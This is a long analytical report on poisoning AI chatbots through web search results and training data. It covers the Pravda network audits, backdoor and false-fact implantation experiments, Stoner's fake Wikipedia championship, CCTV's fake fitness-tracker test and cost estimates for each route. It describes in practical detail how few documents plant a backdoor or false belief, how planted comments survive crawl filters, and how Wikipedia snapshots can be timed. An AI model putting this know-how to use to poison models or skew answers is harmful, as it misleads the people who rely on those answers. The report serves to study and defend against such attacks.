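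NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It used three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt intended to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no clear response in the rest. In 56 answers, or 12%, they linked to Pravda articles that contained false claims.

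Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. In April 2025, about seven weeks after NewsGuard published its audit, they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They ran each prompt four times per chatbot in each of two cities, Manchester and Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Almost all the citations came from Copilot, and only four of the 34 answers used them to support the false claim.

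The type of prompt made a clear difference:

| Type of prompt | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Three widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Five prompts from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 |
| Five narrow claims from Pravda articles | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda citations would have appeared for all types of prompt. Because they appeared only for narrow claims, the researchers attribute the citations to data voids.

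That argument doesn't rule out deliberate flooding, because a flood of articles should have the most effect where few genuine pages compete with it. Alyukov and colleagues respond that Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, so it doesn't seem to be targeting voids. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without targeting them. Neither study could show whether the articles had entered the models' training data, because web search alone can explain the citations.

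Differences in method also explain part of the gap between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard included prompts intended to produce misinformation, and it counted an answer as misinformation if the chatbot repeated a claim with only a note of caution. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its coding scheme. Their own study was small, covering four chatbots and three widely debunked claims.

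Timing may have mattered too. When NewsGuard asked ten chatbots why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned the social network Truth Social, six repeated the false claim that he had. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and they report no Pravda citations in *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, an appendix to their study. Their more neutral wording could explain the difference, but the companies might also have fixed the problem by then, or coverage of NewsGuard's audit might have given the chatbots other sources to use.

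The two sides agree on more than their headlines suggest. Crovitz, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, had already blamed data voids for such answers in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. A few months before the Harvard study appeared, Sadeghi argued that propagandists fill the voids on purpose. The remaining disagreement is mostly about intent and how often ordinary users ask questions narrow enough to get a false answer.

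Blocking the Pravda network's sites would not remove all the support for its claims. NewsGuard found in a May 2025 audit that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated false Russian claims from other propaganda sites. More trusted pages have also cited Pravda articles. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes how Wikipedia contributors steadily cited them, which could put the same claims on one of the web's most prominent sites.

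### The 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard

In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026, six more recent chatbots with web access debunked false claims about three-quarters of the time on average. NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025, and asked each chatbot a neutral question and a leading question about each claim. The result isn't directly comparable with the 48% in NewsGuard's 2025 audit, which used different claims and included prompts designed to produce misinformation.

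All six chatbots corrected the false premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The monastery is a UNESCO World Heritage Site, so the attack was a prominent event. Meta AI did worse on a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published such a story; the source was a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI didn't warn until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

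NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant results on the first page repeated the false claim uncritically, and an AI answer as a failure if it didn't challenge the claim at all. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the claims they appeared for.

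Google objected that many of the answers NPR counted as failures contained useful context and links, and that such questions are rare. If they are rare, the test overstates how often users see these errors, but an attacker may care only about the few people who ask a particular question. The test could also understate the risk for topics that reliable sources cover least, because NewsGuard had already noticed and investigated every claim the test used.

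The results are some evidence that the balance of available sources matters. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles in a model's training data can greatly improve its answers.

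## How many training documents plant a false belief in a model?

Planting 250 documents in a model's training data can be enough to change how it behaves, but that figure comes from an experiment with backdoors rather than false beliefs. A backdoor is a behaviour planted in training that appears only when a trigger phrase is present. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the training text of 72 models. Each planted document contained the trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it, but the attack failed with 100.

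The backdoor's success depended on the number of planted documents, not on their share of the training data. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens but only 0.00016% of the largest's. The backdoor still worked about equally well in both. A second backdoor, which made a partly trained model switch from English to German, also depended on the number of documents rather than their share. Earlier work had measured such attacks as a percentage of the training data, but these results contradict its implication that an attacker has to plant more documents as training sets grow.

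Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. They also left open whether more complex behaviour takes more documents to plant.

### Why a false fact meets more resistance

A language model learns to predict each word from the words before it. If a trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, the planted documents are the only evidence of what should follow it, and no amount of clean text contradicts them. Another experiment by Souly and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained an assistant on equal numbers of examples in which it complied with harmful requests that contained a trigger and refused those that didn't. The model learned both behaviours. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000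 to 100,000 made little difference.

A false date has no such protection. Every genuine page about the footbridge trains the model to complete the same sentence with 1931. Suppose the training data contain h documents that give 1931 and k that give 1913, and that the model gives 1913 a probability of q. Training tries to reduce the model's total error on these documents, which is

−h ln(1 − q) − k ln q.

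This is smallest when q = k/(h + k), so a model that fits its training data exactly will give 1913 the higher probability only if k is greater than h. The flip number is then h + 1, as in a plain majority vote.

Real models may not follow this formula, because a model might learn nothing from three pages among billions, and post-training can change what it learned earlier. The formula is still a useful baseline for the experiments on false beliefs. In most of them, a model's "belief" is the answer it gives the higher probability.

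### Changing which brand a model prefers

In an early test, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were planted. In one version of the attack, the planted text was made-up conversations that always favored one product over another, such as HP printers over Epson printers, or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison. The attack used no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked about the subject. The effect was still measurable after post-training, and one model generated the claim that Texas is slightly smaller than California, with made-up areas for both. The paper also reports success with 0.001% planted text, but only for a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish.

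At 0.1%, the planted text came to 100 million tokens, compared with about 420,000 in the 250 backdoor documents. Graf and colleagues tested smaller amounts. They estimated how many planted comments reach a training set, and also trained models on comments that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's brand than to the same statement with the names swapped.

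This figure was 52.5% for a clean model with 1.3 billion parameters. It rose by 11.2 points to 63.7% when planted comments made up 0.001% of the training tokens. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, the difference from a clean model was only 2.3 points.

The larger models trained on more text, so the same percentage meant more planted comments. Converting some of the percentages into approximate amounts makes the pattern clearer:

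| Planted tokens | Model size (parameters) | All training tokens | Shift before tuning, in points | Shift after tuning, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 2.6 billion | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 2.6 billion | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 280,000 | 709 million | 28 billion | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 6 billion | 16.0 | 5.3 |
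| 2.6 million | 65 million | 2.6 billion | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 28 billion | 17.6 | 2.7 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 18.7 | 3.3 |

Before tuning, the shift depends mainly on how much planted text the model was trained on. With a little under 300,000 planted tokens, the models with 65 million and 709 million parameters shifted by similar amounts, although the larger one was trained on 11 times as much text overall. This resembles the backdoor result, perhaps because few web pages directly contradict the claim that Citroën is better than Renault. The planted comments were short, so 520,000 tokens would be roughly 10,000 comments.

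Instruction tuning removed most of the shift, especially in the larger models, even when more text was planted. When planted comments made up 0.1% of the tokens, 100 times the lowest rate, the largest model's shift after tuning was only 2.6 points. No shift remained when the comments lacked labels such as "Q:" and "A:" and so looked more like ordinary text. Each pair of brands had 20 test questions, so a difference of two or three points could be noise.

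These results are hard to reconcile with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that planted beliefs persist. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters, and their pretraining and post-training data also differed, so it isn't clear why the results differ.

Planted text can also affect what a model says about a subject with plenty of reliable coverage. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a popular training dataset, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to spread medical errors, even though most mentions of medical concepts in The Pile came from PubMed's collections of medical research, according to the paper.

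At a rate of 0.001%, an attacker would need to plant 59 million tokens in a training set as large as Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens, or 118,000 documents of 500 tokens each. If the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the training set, as in the backdoor experiments, the attacker would need far fewer.

### Implanting one specific fact

The most direct counts come from AI safety researchers, who sometimes need a model that treats a false statement as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) took Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been trained as an assistant, and trained it further on machine-written news articles, textbook pages and other documents that all assumed the same false fact. They tried 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, averaging about 500 tokens each, and the model usually began to give the false answer somewhere between 2,000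 and 10,000.

Plausible claims needed fewer documents. With 10,000, the model usually accepted false claims about recent events, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022. It also accepted technical errors, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. Adding still more documents increased acceptance of claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, but the model was more likely to reject these than plausible claims when it examined them critically.

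The probability that the original model gave the false answer accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. That suggests that false versions of well-known facts should be harder to plant, since the model gives them a low probability. But the test didn't separate how well known a fact was from how plausible its false version sounded. A wrong opening year for the Brooklyn Bridge would contradict a well-known fact without sounding absurd.

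The false belief was about equally strong whether the training documents named fictional people and institutions, real and respected ones, or none. What mattered was that the documents stated the claim clearly and agreed on the details. In retrieval, by contrast, Gemini Deep Research adopted a false conclusion far more often when the planted documents came from prestigious institutions.

Training a model repeatedly on the same documents could partly replace using a larger collection. When Slocum and colleagues used fewer distinct documents but kept the total amount of training fixed, they planted plausible facts just as well. For one implausible fact, cutting the collection from 40,000 distinct documents to 2,000 lowered the share of false answers from 80% to 50%.

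A real attacker would probably need more documents than these experiments suggest. The researchers trained the model on the planted documents last, after post-training, so no later stage could weaken their effect. They also mixed these documents with general web pages, few of which would have stated the true fact. Documents planted in pretraining data would appear alongside genuine pages on the subject, and instruction tuning would follow.

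In a more recent study, *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used a similar number of documents. They applied the standard method with 10,000 documents per fact to a model with 8 billion parameters. They chose the number of documents in advance and did not look for the minimum.

The researchers also compared 1, 10, 100 and 500 documents per fact to see how well a model could learn to accept any fact stated in its prompt. They trained one model on documents about 40 false facts, with a statement of the fact before each document, and tested it on 80 other facts. Its responses agreed with the stated fact 30% of the time before training, 44% after training on one document per fact, 46% with 10, 56% with 100 and 57% with 500. These figures measure how well the model learned to accept a prompt, not how many documents it takes to plant a false belief.

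### Whether famous facts resist

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tried to overwrite facts that almost every model knows, such as that the cheetah is the fastest animal and that hockey players hit a puck. They took four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and continued their pretraining on passages about 52 facts, written as news, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and so on. Some passages gave the true answer and the rest gave a plausible false one, such as "tiger" or "ball". The share of false answers rose steeply with the share of false passages:

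| False passages in the training set | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, up to about 64% |

The earlier formula predicts a tie when there are equal numbers of true and false passages. The true version did somewhat better, which suggests that the models' earlier knowledge still had some influence on their answers. But its lead was modest, since about 30% of the answers gave neither version.

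The number of passages was also fairly small. A run had 12,000 steps with four passages each, or about 900 passages per fact if the researchers divided them evenly. When every passage was false, the models' preferences visibly changed after about 1,000 steps, or around 80 passages per fact. A model would usually keep the true answer for a long time and then switch quickly.

Surprisingly, common facts shifted more than specialised ones. The training set contained only passages about the 52 facts, so a common fact had no more true passages than a specialised one, and its only advantage was what the models had learned before. In an ordinary crawl, the planted passages about cheetahs would appear alongside thousands of pages that give the right answer, so the result doesn't show that famous facts are easier targets on the web.

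Such a narrow training set also damaged the models' other abilities. They did much worse on a common-sense test, and late in training their explanations broke down into loops and fragments. Some of the false answers may therefore be due to this wider damage, not just to learning a false fact.

*Misinformation without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) also targeted famous facts, training models on statements that gave the wrong capital for a country, such as Berlin for France. After 500 false statements per country, two small Qwen models each preferred the false capital in 18 of 33 cases. After 1,000, all eight models in the main test preferred it at least 95.8% of the time on average. Again, the false statements replaced true ones, so only the models' earlier knowledge contradicted them.

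### When a changed answer doesn't change a decision

An attacker may want to influence what a model does with a fact, not only how it answers a quiz question. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a game in which the model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether a country's capital is one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the city, out of eight, that best fits the answers.

After training on 1,000 false statements, the models almost always preferred the false capital when asked directly, but their answers led to it in only 2.7% to 21.3% of games. That was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than for matching models trained on the true capitals. The false statements also caused other errors. For Gemma-2-9B, the rate of false-capital picks rose by 10.3 points, but the rate of correct picks fell by 26.4 points. A mixture of true and false answers can point to a third city.

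The type of document may explain why the false capitals had so little influence on the game. Tian and Rizoiu used short statements built from templates. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, implanted facts did affect other tasks. A model trained to treat 450°F as the normal temperature for baking cakes used that figure when it wrote code for a smart oven. This carry-over was much stronger when the documents were more varied, although variety hardly affected answers to direct questions. An attacker who wants to change decisions may therefore need both more documents and more variety among them.

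A model can also answer a direct question correctly and still make the wrong decision. After 500 false statements per country, the smallest Qwen model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but its confidence in that answer had fallen almost to zero. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the pick changed from the true capital to the false one.

Retraining the models on the true capitals corrected their answers but not always their decisions. In one experiment, corrected models preferred the true capital at least 96.4% of the time, but their picks in the game were right only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Clean models given the same correction picked correctly 88.4% of the time. Most of this loss in accuracy disappeared when the original training data contained both the false statements and the true ones. Both correction experiments used a single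 small model.

A real rumour had a similar effect. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu included 100 passages based on the posts in a further 256,000 tokens of training. Afterwards, 15 of the models' 36 answers about the fires stated that there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

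Seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183, so a check for the false number would have missed the other eight. In a follow-up, passages that mentioned "arrests for arson" led to the false story in 58% of answers, even when the passages gave the correct figure of 24.

### Why consistent falsehoods do better than scattered errors

Truth-discovery algorithms were much more vulnerable when all the fake sources made the same false claim, and coordinated falsehoods are also more effective in training. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some training sets the errors were random, while in others every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. Krestnikov then compared the probability each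 model assigned to the correct solution with the combined probability of all the wrong solutions that the program generating the errors could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would assign the correct solution 50% of the total probability of correct and wrong solutions.

In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 59.0% when errors were random and 48.8% when they followed a consistent false rule. With consistent errors, the share stayed within one percentage point of 50% in models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters. Training therefore modestly filtered out random errors but generally not consistent ones. The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem, for which the correct solution's share was 55.6%. In the smallest models, training did not filter out even random errors.

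The difference seems to depend on whether a model can predict the error. A consistent false rule gives the same wrong answer every time, so a model can learn it from the question just as it learns the right answer. In a further test, Krestnikov kept the same list of possible wrong answers but changed the method for choosing among them in the training data. The correct share was between 54% and 57% when the choice was random, and between 43% and 45% when it depended on a single digit in the problem, which a model can learn to use.

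An earlier version of the paper argued that models favour the truth because it has a shorter description and so is easier to compress. Krestnikov withdrew this claim after two follow-up experiments failed to support it.

Consistent errors are also more effective than random ones because they all make the same wrong answer more likely. Random errors divide the probability among many wrong answers, so the correct answer can be the most likely even with less than half the total. When the 86-million-parameter models had to write out their solutions, those trained on random errors solved 52.8% of problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained on a consistent false rule.

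The models also failed to filter out consistent errors in ordinary prose. For another training set, Krestnikov made the same substitutions throughout half of the Wikipedia paragraphs, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". The models preferred the original version of a paragraph in only 46% to 49% of cases.

### How the flip number might grow with honest support

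Krestnikov also tried unequal mixtures of correct solutions and consistent errors. Models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% of pairs when 80% were false. These models had no earlier knowledge, and they usually preferred the more common kind of solution, as the formula predicts.

This test and the one by Churina and colleagues come closest to showing how many false documents it takes to outweigh a given number of true ones. But both varied the proportions, so more false text always meant less true text. Slocum and colleagues varied only the number of false documents. Apparently no published experiment has varied the numbers of true and false documents independently, so nobody has measured how the flip number in training grows with the number of true documents.

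The results suggest that there is a minimum number of documents an attacker must plant. Three honest pages about the footbridge would do little to counter a false year, but the attacker would still have to plant enough text for the model to learn it. In the experiments on specific facts, this took from about 80 short passages to several thousand documents, depending on the model and the method. In search, a single page was enough for AI systems to describe Thomas Germain as a hot-dog champion.

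For a famous fact, the main obstacle is probably the number of true statements. If a training set had a million true pages about the Brooklyn Bridge, 10,000 planted ones would be only about 1% of the total. In the experiment by Churina and colleagues, models gave the false answer less than a tenth of the time when false passages made up 10% of the text. But this comparison assumes that proportions matter at this scale, and the backdoor experiments give some reason to doubt that.

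State media and the networks that copy them are among the few publishers that could produce that many documents. The Pravda network publishes an estimated 3.6 million articles a year. If it were pushing 1,000 false claims, it would average 3,600 articles per claim, which is within the range in which Llama 3.3 70B began to accept plausible falsehoods. But this comparison assumes that every article enters the training data, states its claim clearly and keeps its effect through post-training.

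## Which is cheaper, poisoning search results or training data?

Poisoning search results is much cheaper when nobody else has written about the claim. One or two pages can change an AI system's answer within hours. Teaching a model a false claim through its training data usually takes thousands of documents and months of waiting, and later training may weaken the effect. For a famous claim, either method could be cheaper, because nobody has measured how many false documents it takes to outweigh many true ones in training.

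### A world title for $12

In *Or How I Learned To Poison The LLM Supply Chain*, published in April 2026, the engineer Stoner describes faking a world championship win in 6 Nimmt!, a card game that apparently has no world championship. Stoner registered 6nimmt.com for about $12, posted a machine-written press release about the win there, and then added a paragraph to Wikipedia's article on the game, citing only the press release. The work took about 20 minutes, and several leading chatbots later named Stoner as champion.

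The Wikipedia paragraph took its claim from the press release, so a model that reads both pages finds agreement that comes from a single false source. Stoner planted the two pages together, so the test doesn't show whether one of them would have been enough.

Most of the attack's strength came from editing Wikipedia, which is free. Anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, and it already has the reputation that a newly registered domain lacks. Link spammers discovered the same thing and switched from building their own pages to placing links on established sites.

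The topic also had few sources. Stoner estimated that a search for the game's world champion returned about ten meaningful ones, none of which named a real champion. For more than a year, from early 2025 until Stoner published the account, nobody noticed that the Wikipedia paragraph was false. It was then removed within minutes.

### What Chinese companies pay for a place in AI answers

On 15 March 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV used its annual consumer-rights show to expose companies that sell places in AI answers. For this investigation, which Bi and colleagues mention, CCTV had an industry insider buy a program called Liqing on a shopping site and enter details of the Apollo-9, a fitness tracker that doesn't exist. The program wrote more than a dozen articles praising features such as "quantum entanglement sensing".

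According to the text of the segment in Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?*, the insider first posted two articles. Two hours later, a chatbot asked about the Apollo-9 by name repeated the invented features, using one of those articles as its source. Over the next three days, the insider posted 11 more: eight expert reviews, two industry rankings and one user review, all fictional. Two chatbots asked to recommend a health bracelet then put the Apollo-9 high on their lists.

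The second question was harder for the attacker because the Apollo-9 had to compete with every real bracelet on the market. By then the insider had published 13 articles, but CCTV didn't test any number between two and 13, so fewer than 13 might have been enough.

Published prices vary with the service:

- Liqing's operator told CCTV that websites charge a few dozen yuan to publish an article. At about 6.9 yuan to the dollar, that is roughly $3 to $13.
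- Three-month subscriptions on Chinese shopping sites cost between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765), according to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026).
- Shaping what chatbots tell investors about a listed company costs about 50,000 yuan ($7,200) a quarter, according to Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026).

The vendors promise a lot for this money. CGTN (2026) reported that one claimed to have served more than 200 clients in a year and to be able to put a product in the top three on virtually any AI platform. Caixin Global describes vendors who guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask about a company's earnings will see the tailored version. Neither outlet reports a test of these sales claims.

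The vendors sell fake corroboration. One told reporters that the key is to "build a sufficient evidence chain", so that the AI system finds the same claim in several places when it cross-checks (quoted in English in City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI*, 2026). The insider in CCTV's test likewise advised using many articles written from different angles.

The subscriptions also show that staying in search results takes continued work. A vendor told CCTV that AI platforms change their algorithms every week, so the company has to keep publishing to hold a client's position. A year of the subscriptions listed above would cost about $2,100 to $19,000, and a year of the investor service about $29,000.

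Poisoning AI answers costs far more in a crowded market. Liqing's operator said that an AI answer has room for five or at most ten phone brands, and that a manufacturer with an advertising budget of over 100 million yuan could easily spend several million on poisoning. That is hundreds of thousands of dollars, whereas the Apollo-9 took 13 articles. The figure was an offhand one from someone who sells the service, but it fits the idea that prominence raises the price.

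### How a comment gets into training data

Training data has no comparable price list. The best evidence on the share of planted text that gets through is HALFLIFE, the method Graf and colleagues used to estimate how many comments on other people's web pages would end up in a training set. It multiplies the chances of passing three stages:

1. *The page must accept comments.* In a late-2025 crawl by Common Crawl, which publishes copies of web pages that many developers train on, 3.4% of the sampled pages had comment sections.
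2. *The comment must survive conversion to plain text.* In stored copies of the pages, the researchers replaced real comments with planted ones averaging about 38 words. A standard extraction program kept 71.9% of them.
3. *The page must pass the filters.* Rules about length, repetition and blocked addresses let 28.8% of the pages through. A language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a program that scores writing quality kept 47.1% of the remainder. Together, the filters let 5.5% through.

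Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place the 250 documents needed for a backdoor.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of a crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, the dataset behind the Olmo 3 models. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of its documents. The comparison assumes someone comments on every page that allows comments.

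The wording of a comment seems to matter little at the filtering stage. About 7.2% of pages with their original comments passed the filters, not much higher than the 5.5% for pages with planted ones. Having GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds with feedback from the filters did not significantly improve survival. The filters evaluate whole pages, so whether a short comment survives depends mostly on the rest of the page.

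HALFLIFE leaves out several obstacles. Site owners delete spam and block automated posting, but the researchers tested posting only on their own copies of a blogging platform, to avoid harming real sites. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 23% accepted comments without an account. If moderators removed nine out of ten comments, the attacker would have to try 1.9 million pages instead of 190,000. A crawler also has to visit the page after the comment appears. The estimate uses one public crawl and one public set of filters. Large AI companies have their own crawls and filters, and their filters could be stricter or looser.

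On the other hand, the estimate may be too low because it averages over all pages, including those in other languages, which a person writing in English would probably skip. If every page that failed the language filter was in another language, about 10% of comments on English pages would get through, instead of 4%.

Buying advertising slots that outside networks fill automatically would put an attacker's text in front of human readers but not into the training set. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million of these slots and found no text advertisements in the stored pages. The advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code, usually inside a frame that text extraction can't read.

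Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, claims that one brand is better than another survived rewriting in 65.3% of documents, but the random characters of a gibberish backdoor survived in only 1.2%. If a developer rewrote everything, this kind of backdoor would be harder to plant than a false belief, because an attacker would need about 21,000 documents to get 250 gibberish ones through, but about 3,100 to get 2,000 false claims through.

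### The $60 attack of 2023

An earlier and much-quoted price comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). The paper studied a different kind of dataset, which lists the web addresses and captions of images but doesn't include the image files. Each developer downloads the images separately, sometimes years later. By then some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys them can put different images at the old addresses.

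An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M's roughly 408 million images for $60 a year, which is about 41,000 images at 0.15 cents each. Every later download of the dataset would have included those images. Researchers bought a few domains for each dataset they studied, served only error messages, and recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a simulation on their own computers, replacing 1,000 images changed how a model classified a chosen picture in 60% of cases. They searched two datasets for signs that anyone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

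This price is for an attack that lets the attacker control images but not their captions, so it is not the price of planting a false sentence. The attack also needs a dataset that developers download from the original sites. Common Crawl distributes the stored pages themselves, so buying a domain after the crawl does not change them.

The same paper describes an attack on text training data through Wikipedia. Developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia produced twice a month on a predictable schedule. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before the copying program reaches the article stays in that snapshot permanently.

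After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of the ten datasets they had studied, six added integrity checks, which store a fingerprint of each file so that downloaders can detect changes. The researchers also warned Wikipedia and recommended copying articles in random order or holding back recent edits until moderators can check them. But three image-text datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no fingerprints. In February 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* still described poisoning of web-scale datasets as "increasingly practical".

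Stoner's edit needed no careful timing because nobody reverted it. At two snapshots a month, a paragraph that stays up for 14 months appears in about 28 of them. Volunteers watch famous articles more closely, so timing matters most for edits to those.

### The two routes side by side

| | Search results | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Documents needed | One or two on an empty topic, as Stoner and CCTV showed; three of ten for 36% success in Luo and Chen's brand test | 250 for a backdoor, according to Souly and colleagues; 2,000 to 10,000 for a plausible false fact in Slocum and colleagues' tests |
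| Share that gets through | At least one in 13 posts in Liu and colleagues' purchase; 57% to 76% of runs for one page that already ranks, in Zhang and colleagues' tests | 0.13% of all pages tried, or 4% of pages with comments, from Graf and colleagues |
| Price per document | $1.08 in Liu and colleagues' purchase; a few dozen yuan, according to Huanqiu | Assumption: 10 cents per comment posted |
| Delay | Two hours in CCTV's test, according to Huanqiu | Assumption: several months for crawling, filtering and training |
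| Persistence | Over a year for Stoner's edit; constant reposting for vendors, according to Huanqiu | Assumption: as long as the model stays in use, though Graf and colleagues found a much smaller effect after tuning |
| Reach | Assumption: any system that retrieves the page, but only for matching questions | Assumption: any model trained on the same data, even without web access |
| Removal | Minutes after exposure, according to Stoner | Possibly retraining from scratch, according to Graf and colleagues |

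Someone who plants a page in search results can test it on a chatbot the same day and publish more if it didn't work. With training data, the attacker has to guess how much to plant and may not find out whether it worked until a company releases its next model. By then, old comments may have disappeared and the filters may have changed, so the attacker learns little about what to do differently.

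Poisoning training data offers greater reach in return. A successful attack could affect several companies' models if they all use the same public crawl, and it would work even when a chatbot answers without searching. It would also be hard to trace, since an answer based on training data doesn't link to the comment that caused it.

### What a false date might cost

The footbridge that opened in 1931 and the Brooklyn Bridge can serve as the obscure and the famous case. The attacker wants AI systems to give a false opening year for each. The following prices are an illustration, and they depend on these assumptions:

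- In search, the attacker needs four fakes for the footbridge, and six for the Brooklyn Bridge with a link farm of about 2,200 pages behind each. These numbers come from the earlier example with three bridges.
- Each fake has its own $12 domain, each farm page costs $1, and the search engine ignores half of what the attacker builds.
- In training, each comment costs 10 cents to post, 4% of comments get through, and finding pages that accept them costs nothing.
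- The footbridge takes 2,000 training documents. The Brooklyn Bridge takes 10,000 if true pages barely affect the number needed, or a million if the false documents have to match a million true ones.

For the footbridge, the search attack costs $96, the price of eight domains. The text costs almost nothing and no page has to outrank another, so nearly all the money is spent on making one person look like several. Using free blogs instead of separate domains would bring the cost close to zero.

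The training attack on the footbridge takes about 51,000 comments and costs $5,100, 53 times as much as poisoning the search results. The attacker has to pay for the minimum number of documents it takes to teach a model the false date, plus the more than 48,000 comments that never reach the training set. The three honest pages don't affect this price.

For the Brooklyn Bridge, the search attack costs about $26,000. The domains account for only $144 of that, and the rest goes to search rank. If the model already knows the right year, the attacker needs eight places instead of six, and the cost rises to about $3.5 million.

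The cost of the training attack on the Brooklyn Bridge depends on how many documents it needs. It costs about $25,000 if 10,000 are enough and $2.5 million if it takes a million. The larger attack would require posting 25 million comments, which site owners would probably notice.

The ranges for the two routes nearly match only because of the assumed prices. If comments cost $1.08 each, as posts did when Liu and colleagues bought them, both training figures for the famous bridge and the figure for the footbridge would be about eleven times as high.

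The uncertainty within each range is more informative, because each price varies by a factor of about 100 depending on one unknown. For search, the unknown is how strongly the model relies on what it has already learned. For training data, it is whether the flip number grows with the number of true documents.

The search price for the Brooklyn Bridge is also closer to an upper limit than to a likely price. If one of the top results is a page where anyone can post, as was often the case in Luo and Chen's shopping searches, the attacker can add a comment there for about a dollar instead of paying for a link farm.

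The two attacks also differ in strength. In Graf and colleagues' larger models, instruction tuning removed most of the shift caused by planted comments. The $5,100 attack on the footbridge might therefore have no effect by the time the public uses the model, while the $96 attack works on the finished product.

### When one route helps or blocks the other

Search results can override what a model has learned. When Luo and Chen asked for recommendations without supplying any pages, the models named one of the invented brands in 5 of 1,680 answers, or 0.3%. When they supplied ten pages, three of them altered, the figure rose to 42.7%. The invented brand came first in 57% of the answers that included it.

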